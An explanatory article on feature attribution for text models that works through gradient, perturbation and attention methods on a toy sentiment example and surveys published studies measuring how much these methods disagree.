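# Disagreement among gradient, perturbation and attention attributions on the same text predictions

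## What the methods compute and how their agreement is scored

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of its input. For a model that reads text, an attribution is a list of scores showing how much each word or piece of a word mattered to the output. Engineers use these lists to debug classifiers and to check whether a model relies on words that should be irrelevant. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) gives the example of a content moderator who has to work out why a filter flagged a long post as misinformation, and who could start from the highest-scoring words.

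Gradient methods score words by differentiating the model's output. Perturbation methods remove words and record how the output changes, and attention explanations reuse weights that the model already computes. These methods often rank the words differently for the same prediction by the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this conflict in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and their term also covers the lack of a principled way to resolve it. Some researchers conclude that certain methods must be wrong, others that the methods measure different things. Judging between these views requires being precise about what each method calculates and what it means for two lists of scores to agree.

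### One prediction

A sentiment classifier decides whether a review is positive. Given the sentence "the film was not bad", it first splits the text into five tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers learned in training. Further layers turn the embeddings into a raw score for each class, called a logit, which the model then converts to a probability. Below, $x$ stands for the whole input, $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, $f(x)$ for the logit of "positive", and $\phi_i$ for the attribution score of token $i$.

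Nobody can work through a real classifier by hand, so an invented one will serve for the arithmetic. Each embedding in it is a single number, 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is blank:

$$f(x) = 0.1\,x_{\text{the}} + 0.6\,x_{\text{film}} + 0.3\,x_{\text{was}} - 2\,x_{\text{bad}} + 3\,x_{\text{not}}\,x_{\text{bad}}$$

On its own, "bad" lowers the logit by 2. The last term adds 3 only when "not" and "bad" are both present. The full sentence scores 2.0, "the film was bad" scores −1.0, and five blanks score 0. The formula does not determine how to divide the 3 points between "not" and "bad". Most of the differences between methods in this small example come from that term.

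### Gradient methods

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of $f$, which measure how fast the logit changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The simplest score for a token is the gradient norm $\lVert \partial f/\partial x_i \rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives for the numbers in the token's embedding. It measures sensitivity and is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token pushed the prediction up or down.

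Gradient × input restores the sign by multiplying each derivative by the value it belongs to and adding up over the embedding:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, gradient × input is the coefficient times the feature value, which practitioners routinely inspect. In the invented classifier, the derivative for "not" is $3x_{\text{bad}} = 3$ and the derivative for "bad" is $-2 + 3x_{\text{not}} = 1$. The scores are therefore 3 for "not", 1 for "bad", and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "film", "was" and "the". They add up to 5.0, although the sentence scores only 2.0, because the method counts the three points for the combination of "not" and "bad" twice, once for each word. The gradient score that Jain and Wallace (2019) use in *Attention is not Explanation* amounts to the absolute value of gradient × input, except that they hold the model's attention weights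 fixed when they differentiate.

Both scores depend only on the slope at the input itself, so they can miss a variable that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient × input gives no credit to the only variable, a problem called saturation.

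Integrated Gradients is their remedy. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, draws a straight line from it to the real input, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. On the saturated function, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. A token's score is the sum of the results for the numbers in its embedding. The scores must add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. If they do not, the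 approximation needs more points.

With five blanks as the baseline, every input in the invented classifier equals $\alpha$ at fraction $\alpha$ of the path. The slope for "not" is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and the slope for "bad" is $-2 + 3\alpha$, which averages −0.5. The other three words keep their weights as scores, and the five scores add up to 2.0, as they should. So "bad" has a negative score here, whereas gradient × input gave it a positive one.

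A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious counterpart. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, though they concede that it corresponds to no valid input. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens (the filler that brings texts to equal length), mask tokens, an average embedding, and random text as alternatives. The choice matters because Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the model's output for the actual text and its output for the baseline.

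*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also needs a reference input. It compares each neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on the reference and passes the differences backwards through the network, so a signal gets through even where the gradient is zero. Its scores also sum to the change in output. DeepLIFT takes a single backward pass, while Integrated Gradients takes dozens or hundreds.

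### Perturbation methods

Leave-one-out is the most direct of these. Delete a token, run the model again, and record the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input without token $i$. Without "not", the logit of the example falls from 2.0 to −1.0, so "not" scores 3. Without "bad", it falls to 1.0, so "bad" scores 1. These match the gradient × input scores exactly, but only because the invented function is a straight line in each variable taken alone. A real network curves, and then an infinitesimal nudge and an outright deletion come apart.

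The name covers several variants. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, use what they call blank-out, which replaces the token with an unknown-word marker and measures the effect on the probability of the correct class. Jain and Wallace delete the word and take half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities, so their score is never negative.

Single deletions give no information about what happens when several words go at once. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers those cases by fitting a simple model to many damaged copies of the input. It runs as follows:

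1. Write the sentence as a row of ones, one per word. Make a masked copy $z'$ by choosing at random how many words to keep, and then which; the others become zeros.
2. Turn each copy back into text $z$ and run the model on it to get $f(z)$.
3. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
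4. Fit a linear function $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$ that makes the weighted squared error $\sum \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ as small as possible. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution.

The original version also limits how many words can have a non-zero coefficient, to keep the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues want $g$ to approximate the model near this input, but not necessarily elsewhere. They call this local fidelity.

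LIME's scores depend on how strongly its weights favor copies close to the original sentence. In the example, if only the full sentence and its five one-word deletions counted, the fit would return the leave-one-out scores, 3 for "not" and 1 for "bad". If all 32 possible copies counted equally, it would return 1.5 and −0.5. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can differ slightly.

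Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are tokens. Let the tokens arrive one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. With $N$ for the set of $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

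The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In the example, "not" adds 3 if "bad" is already there and 0 otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so "not" gets the average, 1.5. Similarly, "bad" adds 1 if "not" is already there and −2 otherwise, so it gets −0.5.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of tokens, which means 32 subsets for five tokens and more than a million for twenty. It also requires a way to represent absent tokens, because a model cannot process a sentence with gaps. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the expected output given the tokens that are present, and then approximate it. For text, a common shortcut is to replace each absent token with a baseline token.

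Their KernelSHAP deals with the cost. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression yields exactly the Shapley values, with no limit on the number of words, if a copy that keeps $|z'|$ of the $n$ tokens has the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

For five tokens, a copy that keeps one or four tokens has weight 0.2, and a copy that keeps two or three has weight 0.067. The formula gives infinite weight to the full sentence and the empty one, so $g$ must match the model exactly on both, and the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the two. For long inputs, KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a sample of the copies.

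The Shapley values equal the Integrated Gradients scores in the example, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the path, while the Shapley calculation gives each variable half. They consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

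Two other methods carry the SHAP name, and both run on gradient machinery. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) set it out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it averages the Integrated Gradients calculation over many baselines drawn from the data:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

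With a single fixed baseline, Grad-SHAP is a random estimate of Integrated Gradients. Deep-SHAP similarly uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to approximate Shapley values. High pairwise agreement between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, or between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, therefore largely reflects how closely the methods are related and should not count as independent confirmation.

### Attention explanations

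Attention is the mechanism by which many language models decide how much of each position's information to mix into a result. In the recurrent models that Jain and Wallace study, a network reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each position. The model computes a compatibility score $s(h_t, Q)$ between that vector and a query $Q$, which may be, for instance, a representation of a question about the text. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total:

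$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp s(h_t, Q)}{\sum_{u} \exp s(h_u, Q)}$$

The prediction depends on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. A raw attention explanation uses $\alpha_t$ as the importance of token $t$. This requires no extra computation, since the model has already computed the weights. The weights are positive and sum to one, so an attention explanation never marks a word as evidence against the prediction.

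Transformers, the design behind current language models, have attention in every layer, usually in several parallel copies called heads. In an encoder, the kind of transformer that classifiers such as BERT use, every position can attend to every other; in a decoder, the kind that generates text, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier ones. By the upper layers the vector at the position of "bad" already contains information from "not". A weight on that position is then no longer a weight on that word. Attention rollout, one of two methods that Abnar and Zuidema propose, traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $W$ and mixes in the identity matrix $I$, to account for the residual connection through which each layer adds its own input to its output. Then it multiplies the matrices from the bottom up:

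$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1$$

For a classifier, researchers usually use the classification token's row of the attention matrix. This special token comes before the text, and the model bases its decision on the token's final vector.

Matrix multiplication sums over paths, as a two-layer example shows. Suppose the three positions are the classification token, "not" and "bad". In the first layer, "bad" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, and the other two attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.8 to "bad" and 0.2 to itself. Raw attention in the last layer therefore assigns 0.8 to "bad" and 0 to "not". After the correction for the residual connection, the weight from the classification token to "bad" is 0.4, the weight from "bad" to "not" is also 0.4, and the weight from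 "bad" to itself is 0.6. Rollout therefore assigns $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ to "not" and $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ to "bad", and the remaining 0.6 stays with the classification token.

Attention flow, the other method in the same paper, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that can reach each input token. Both methods assume that information moves through the network in proportion to the attention weights or within limits set by them, and they leave out what the rest of each layer does to the vectors. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge these simplifications and advise caution in interpreting the weights.

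### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness and plausibility are both used as standards for a good explanation, and they are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was right.

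An explanation can sound convincing without accurately describing the classifier, or the reverse. A separate text generator trained on human-written explanations may produce excellent-sounding comments on a classifier's decisions, with no guarantee that they have any connection to the classifier. Conversely, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. These words are absurd as evidence of religious belief, but the explanation may well describe the classifier accurately, because "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

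A reader who expects "bad" to count against a film will probably find the −0.5 from Integrated Gradients more plausible than the +1 from gradient × input.

### Scores for agreement

The two attributions of "the film was not bad" can represent any pair of methods. The ranks below are based on absolute values.

| | the | film | was | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
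| Integrated Gradients | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rank, gradient × input | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank, Integrated Gradients | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Kendall's tau compares the tokens two at a time. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same token of the two first, and discordant if they do not. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and no ties:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

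Five tokens make ten pairs, and the two rankings disagree only on the order of "film" and "bad", so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and unrelated lists average 0. Jain and Wallace use tau as their main score and average it over many inputs, as do Neely and colleagues. Tau gives a swap among the least important words the same weight as a swap at the top, which becomes a problem in long texts. Krishna and colleagues use a similar measure, pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of pairs in the same order (0.9 in this example).

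Spearman's correlation uses the distance between the two ranks of each token, $d_i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This formula also assumes no ties. "Film" and "bad" each move by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Spearman's $\rho$ is usually somewhat higher than Kendall's tau on the same lists, so values of the two should not be compared directly.

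Pearson's $r$ drops the ranks and works on the scores themselves. For lists $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

The correlation between the two methods' magnitudes in the table is 0.98. Both methods give "not" by far the largest score, and one large shared value can produce a high correlation by itself.

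All three figures change if the scores keep their signs. "Bad" then drops from third place to last in the Integrated Gradients list, below "the". Tau falls from 0.8 to 0.4, Spearman from 0.9 to 0.4, and Pearson from 0.98 to 0.72. The model and the two methods are the same, so a reported correlation is hard to interpret without knowing whether it uses signed or absolute scores.

Top-k agreement looks only at the top of the list, where most users look. It is the share of the $k$ highest-scored tokens that two methods have in common:

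$$\text{agreement}_k = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(a) \cap \text{top}_k(b)\,|}{k}$$

For $k = 2$, the sets are "not" and "bad" against "not" and "film", which gives 0.5. For $k = 3$, both sets contain "not", "bad" and "film", which gives 1. Krishna and colleagues call this measure feature agreement, select the top tokens by magnitude, and define three stricter versions. Rank agreement counts a shared token only if it has the same rank in both lists. At $k = 3$ only "not" does, so the score is 1/3. Sign agreement counts a shared token only if its influence has the same direction in both lists, which is true of "not" and "film" and gives 2/3. Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same direction, and gives 1/3.

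Random orderings give an average correlation of zero, but their average top-k agreement is above zero and depends on k and the length of the text. Two random orderings of five tokens share, on average, three fifths of their top three, so a top-k agreement of 0.6 would be no better than chance. For $k = 3$ in a text of 300 tokens, chance would give only 0.01.

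## How far the methods disagree on the same prediction

### Attention against gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace set the pattern for these measurements in 2019, when they compared attention weights with gradient scores and with leave-one-out. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that passes information from word to word. Transformers have since replaced such networks for most language tasks, so these findings are about an older kind of model. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler model that processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains nothing about its neighbors. It then combines the vectors in the same attention-weighted sum.

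Jain and Wallace ran both models on twelve tasks. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau for seven of the tasks, with a range where they report a task's classes separately.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of review sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
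| IMDB, sentiment of whole reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia, type of illness from hospital notes | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2, questions that need two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

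If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the two methods put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated lists. So the attention and gradient rankings in the BiLSTM usually agree a little more than unrelated lists would, but almost no more than that on the hockey and baseball posts.

Single predictions scatter widely around these averages. On SST the standard deviation is about 0.2, so a value anywhere from 0 to 0.8 would be unsurprising for one sentence. The average tau is nearly the same for SST sentences and anemia notes, but the correlation is statistically significant for a little under 60% of the sentences and for all of the notes. The notes are more than a hundred times longer, and with that many words even a weak correlation is clearly distinguishable from zero.

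Leave-one-out and gradients agree considerably better with each other than either does with attention. Jain and Wallace report that tau between the two is on average more than 0.2 higher than tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than tau between attention and gradients. Adding these differences to the averages for attention implies a tau of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between leave-one-out and gradients. SNLI is the only dataset where Jain and Wallace found no such advantage.

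Some of the low tau values may reflect the order of the unimportant words, which is nearly arbitrary but still counts toward tau. Jain and Wallace accept that this may lower their results, and *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) says the correlations are often misleading for this reason. But the same noise should also lower tau between gradients and leave-one-out, and between attention and gradients in the averaging model. Both of those values are much higher, so the unimportant words cannot account for the whole result.

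Leave-one-out agrees with attention no better than the gradients do on most tasks, even though the model recomputes its attention weights after each deletion. The disagreement with attention therefore doesn't depend on holding those weights fixed when taking the gradients.

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports the same contrast for two collections of medical records, where tau between attention and gradients is only modest in a BiLSTM but higher in a simple model. Jain and Wallace admit that how high tau must be for attention to count as a reliable explanation is subjective.

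### A recurrent model and a transformer side by side

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. It also added a transformer, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and compared it with a BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace's design. Neely and colleagues republished the full tables in 2022 with a longer discussion.

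Two of the five datasets contain single texts, which are sentences from movie reviews in SST-2 and whole reviews in IMDb. The other three contain pairs, and the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other (MNLI and SNLI) or whether two questions are duplicates (Quora). Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each model from different random seeds and explained 500 randomly chosen test instances per dataset for each copy. LIME used 1,000 masked versions of each text, and methods that need a baseline used padding tokens. The attention attributions were raw weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

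| Model | Methods | SST-2 | IMDb | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| DistilBERT | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DistilBERT | Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| DistilBERT | Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
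| BiLSTM | LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiLSTM | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| BiLSTM | Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

These figures are based on mean Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two methods rank the same words. On the IMDb reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients put about 83% of word pairs in the same order when they explain the BiLSTM, and about 55% when they explain DistilBERT. The lowest mean tau in the full tables is 0.003, for LIME and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT's Quora predictions, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

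In one MNLI pair, the first sentence is "But there are many more who still need our help" and the second is "10,000 people still need our help". DistilBERT has to decide whether the second follows from the first. The methods highlight different words, and their average tau on this prediction is 0.05.

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP agree little on DistilBERT, with a tau between 0.04 and 0.18, even though both approximate Shapley values. The calculation each builds on seems to matter more than the shared target. On SST-2, the tau between the two underlying methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, is 0.05, almost the same as the 0.04 between the two SHAP versions.

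The most closely related methods do agree, but less than one might expect on DistilBERT. There, tau is 0.39 to 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, and 0.45 to 0.60 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. With padding as the only baseline, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP should converge if Grad-SHAP draws enough samples, so a tau of about 0.5 suggests that sampling noise explains some of the low agreement on DistilBERT. It cannot explain all of it, because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT involve no random sampling and the tau between them is still only 0.05 to 0.22.

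The transformer also changes how attention compares with the other methods. In the BiLSTM, the mean tau among the other five methods is 0.43, excluding the two pairs of closely related methods, and the mean between attention and those five is 0.18. Attention therefore agrees less with the other methods than they do with each other, as Jain and Wallace also found. In DistilBERT the corresponding means are 0.11 and 0.17, so attention rollout agrees with the other methods slightly better than they agree with each other. Rejecting attention in DistilBERT for its low correlations would mean rejecting the other methods too.

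Replacing the BiLSTM's learned attention weights with uniform ones changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. This may help explain why attention differs from the other methods in that model, since there is little reason to expect weights that hardly affect accuracy to follow the words that drive the predictions. DistilBERT depended on its attention much more, at least for some tasks. Uniform weights lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 78% to 60%.

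Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is better on single texts (0.27 on average overall) than on pairs of texts (0.19). This difference comes from the BiLSTM. Averaging their published values over the eight combinations of unrelated methods, excluding attention, gives the BiLSTM 0.66 on both sentiment datasets, 0.36 on MNLI, 0.23 on Quora and 0.22 on SNLI. The same averages for DistilBERT are about 0.10 on both sentiment datasets and on SNLI, 0.18 on MNLI and 0.06 on Quora. DistilBERT's highest and lowest averages are both on pair tasks, and Neely and colleagues say that the distinction is unclear for this model.

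### The top of the list

Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on the top $k$ words as well as on the whole list. Their text model was an LSTM, again an older type of model. It sorts sentences from the news collection AG News into four topics. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. They set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length.

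Rank agreement was below 0.1 in most cases. Krishna and colleagues interpret this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, but that overstates the disagreement, because the measure counts a word ranked third on one list and fourth on the other as a complete miss.

Plain top-k agreement is less strict, and it reaches 0.61 for the gradient and gradient × input, which means these two methods share about seven of their eleven top words. Random orderings would share about a quarter of them, since eleven words are a quarter of a typical sentence.

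The gradient methods correlate more with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP when Spearman's correlation is measured on the whole list. Integrated Gradients correlates least with the other three, but still clearly more than with LIME or KernelSHAP. LIME's correlation with the other methods is 0.4 to 0.6, while KernelSHAP's is only 0.2 to 0.4, even though it is closely related to LIME. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the explanations stopped changing, or else used far more samples than earlier work recommends, so randomness is less likely to explain the disagreement here than in the DistilBERT results.

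*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) examines the top of the attribution rankings for a stronger model, DeBERTa-v3, an encoder released in 2021. It applies five methods to medical abstracts that the model had classified correctly zero-shot, meaning without labeled examples for the task. The methods are SHAP, LIME, occlusion (a variant of leave-one-out), input × gradient, and attention multiplied by gradients.

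The study compares the top 20 tokens using the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them. The index gives lower values than top-k agreement. Two lists that share 10 of their 20 tokens have a top-k agreement of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33.

Agreement was highest for abstracts about clear-cut diagnoses and lowest for a broad category of general pathological conditions. In that category, mean agreement across all pairs of methods was 0.17, or about six shared tokens out of 20, and no token appeared in all five lists. The lowest value was 0.036, for LIME and occlusion, even though both are perturbation methods. That is one or two shared tokens, about as many as two random orderings of a 250-token abstract would share.

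### Summaries

Unlike a classifier, which produces one output per text, a summarizer produces a series of words, each with its own attribution over the input. *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) combines these attributions into a single score for each sentence of the article. Its results therefore concern the ranking of sentences, not individual words.

They studied two summarization models, BART and PEGASUS, both transformers with an encoder for the article and a decoder for the summary. BART summarized 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset in one sentence each, and PEGASUS wrote longer summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. They compared LIME, Gradient SHAP (called Grad-SHAP above), DeepLIFT and attention.

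On XSum, the Spearman correlation is 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT, 0.15 between LIME and Gradient SHAP, and 0.10 between attention and LIME. The correlations vary less on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the highest is 0.44 between attention and Gradient SHAP, followed by 0.38 between attention and DeepLIFT, while LIME and Gradient SHAP have a correlation of 0.17. Aswani and Shetty describe attention and DeepLIFT as the most consistent pair on both datasets, which is true for the overlap of top sentences but not for the rank correlations on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

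Some of the overlap figures look better than they are because chance alone would produce much of the overlap. Attention and DeepLIFT share 75% of their top 11 sentences on XSum, but the articles average 431 words, perhaps 20 sentences, and at that length random orderings would share about 55%. Agreement was generally lower on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Aswani and Shetty attribute this to the articles' greater length and complexity. They may be right, but the model changed along with the dataset, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

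They also tried to reduce the disagreement. They grouped each article's sentences by similarity of meaning, had the model summarize each group separately, and compared the explanations within each group. The overlap of top sentences rose, for example from 0.33 to 0.67 at $k = 4$ for attention and Gradient SHAP on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. But a group is much shorter than an article, which raises the overlap by itself. In a group of four sentences, any two methods share all of their top four. Spearman's correlation, which does not have this problem, did not improve, and for attention and DeepLIFT on XSum it fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Each group also has its own summary, so the explanations no longer concern the same prediction.

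### Current language models

None of these models is a decoder-only transformer, the type behind today's chatbots. Pairwise measurements for such models seem to be rare, and none turned up among papers from 2025 and 2026. Researchers do run the methods side by side on decoder-only models, but they score each method against the model's behavior rather than against the other methods.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) evaluates raw attention, four gradient-based methods and a perturbation method on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) similarly evaluates LIME, occlusion and two gradient methods on six models, but with only seven prompts.

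Scores based on removing each method's top tokens are at best indirect evidence of how far the methods disagree. If removing one method's top tokens changes the output more than removing another's, the two lists must differ. But two methods can have equal scores and still put different tokens at the top, because a prompt often contains several words that would each change the answer.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) offers limited evidence of how far attention and perturbation methods disagree. It recounts earlier experiments on identifying which parts of a prompt a language model relied on for its response. Averaged attention did nearly as well as surrogate modeling, a perturbation approach similar to LIME, on some models but not on others. This variation between models of the same general type would be odd if the two methods always picked out the same text, but how much their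 rankings differ remains unknown.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient method called Semantic Scope with a variant that accumulates gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. In the paper's example, the path version gives most of the credit to the earliest tokens and obscures "Columbia", the word that matters most for the meaning. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to concentrate attention on the first few tokens. Because the two methods differ only in the path, the result suggests that even a small change to a gradient method can alter the explanation considerably. However, this is a single example.

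*DMDIntel* (2026) lists the top tokens from SHAP and Integrated Gradients for example sentences in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For a sentence with negative sentiment, SHAP ranks "trash" first in the Llama model. Integrated Gradients' top tokens match the paper's reference words less well than SHAP's and differ more between the two models. The comparison covers only a handful of sentences.

*CALM* (2026), which proposes a language model with a component for cultural context, shows more agreement between methods. SHAP and LIME assign high scores to largely the same words, among them "terrorist", "criminals" and "sexist". But the comparison averages each word's score over a whole test set, and a loaded word can have a high average under both methods even if they rank it very differently in many individual sentences. The result is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree on a single prediction.

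### What repeats and what does not

The most dependable finding is that methods agree when they share a calculation. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP are close in both of Neely and colleagues' models, as are DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, and the gradient methods cluster together in Krishna and colleagues' LSTM. Methods of the same general type can still disagree. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both pass signals backward through the network, but their attributions are nearly unrelated on DistilBERT. LIME and occlusion both mask words, but they barely agree in the worst category of the medical abstracts.

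Agreement also falls when the model combines information from different words more thoroughly. Jain and Wallace found this when they replaced the averaging model with the BiLSTM, and Neely and colleagues found it when they replaced the BiLSTM with DistilBERT. Both kept the texts the same, so their results are better evidence than any comparison between studies. The results don't identify the cause because the models differ in several ways.

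The methods agree less on tasks that pair two texts than on single-text tasks, but only in recurrent models, and not in every experiment. In Jain and Wallace's results, agreement between attention and gradients is low for questions about news articles, but for SNLI, which also pairs two texts, it is about the same as for the sentiment tasks.

The evidence that the methods disagree more on longer texts is mixed. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on text than on tables with a few columns, and suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Aswani and Shetty found lower agreement on longer articles, which fits that suggestion. But Jain and Wallace found a tau of about 0.4 between attention and gradients both for sentences of 19 tokens and for hospital notes of more than 2,000 tokens. In Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed more on whole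 reviews than on single sentences.

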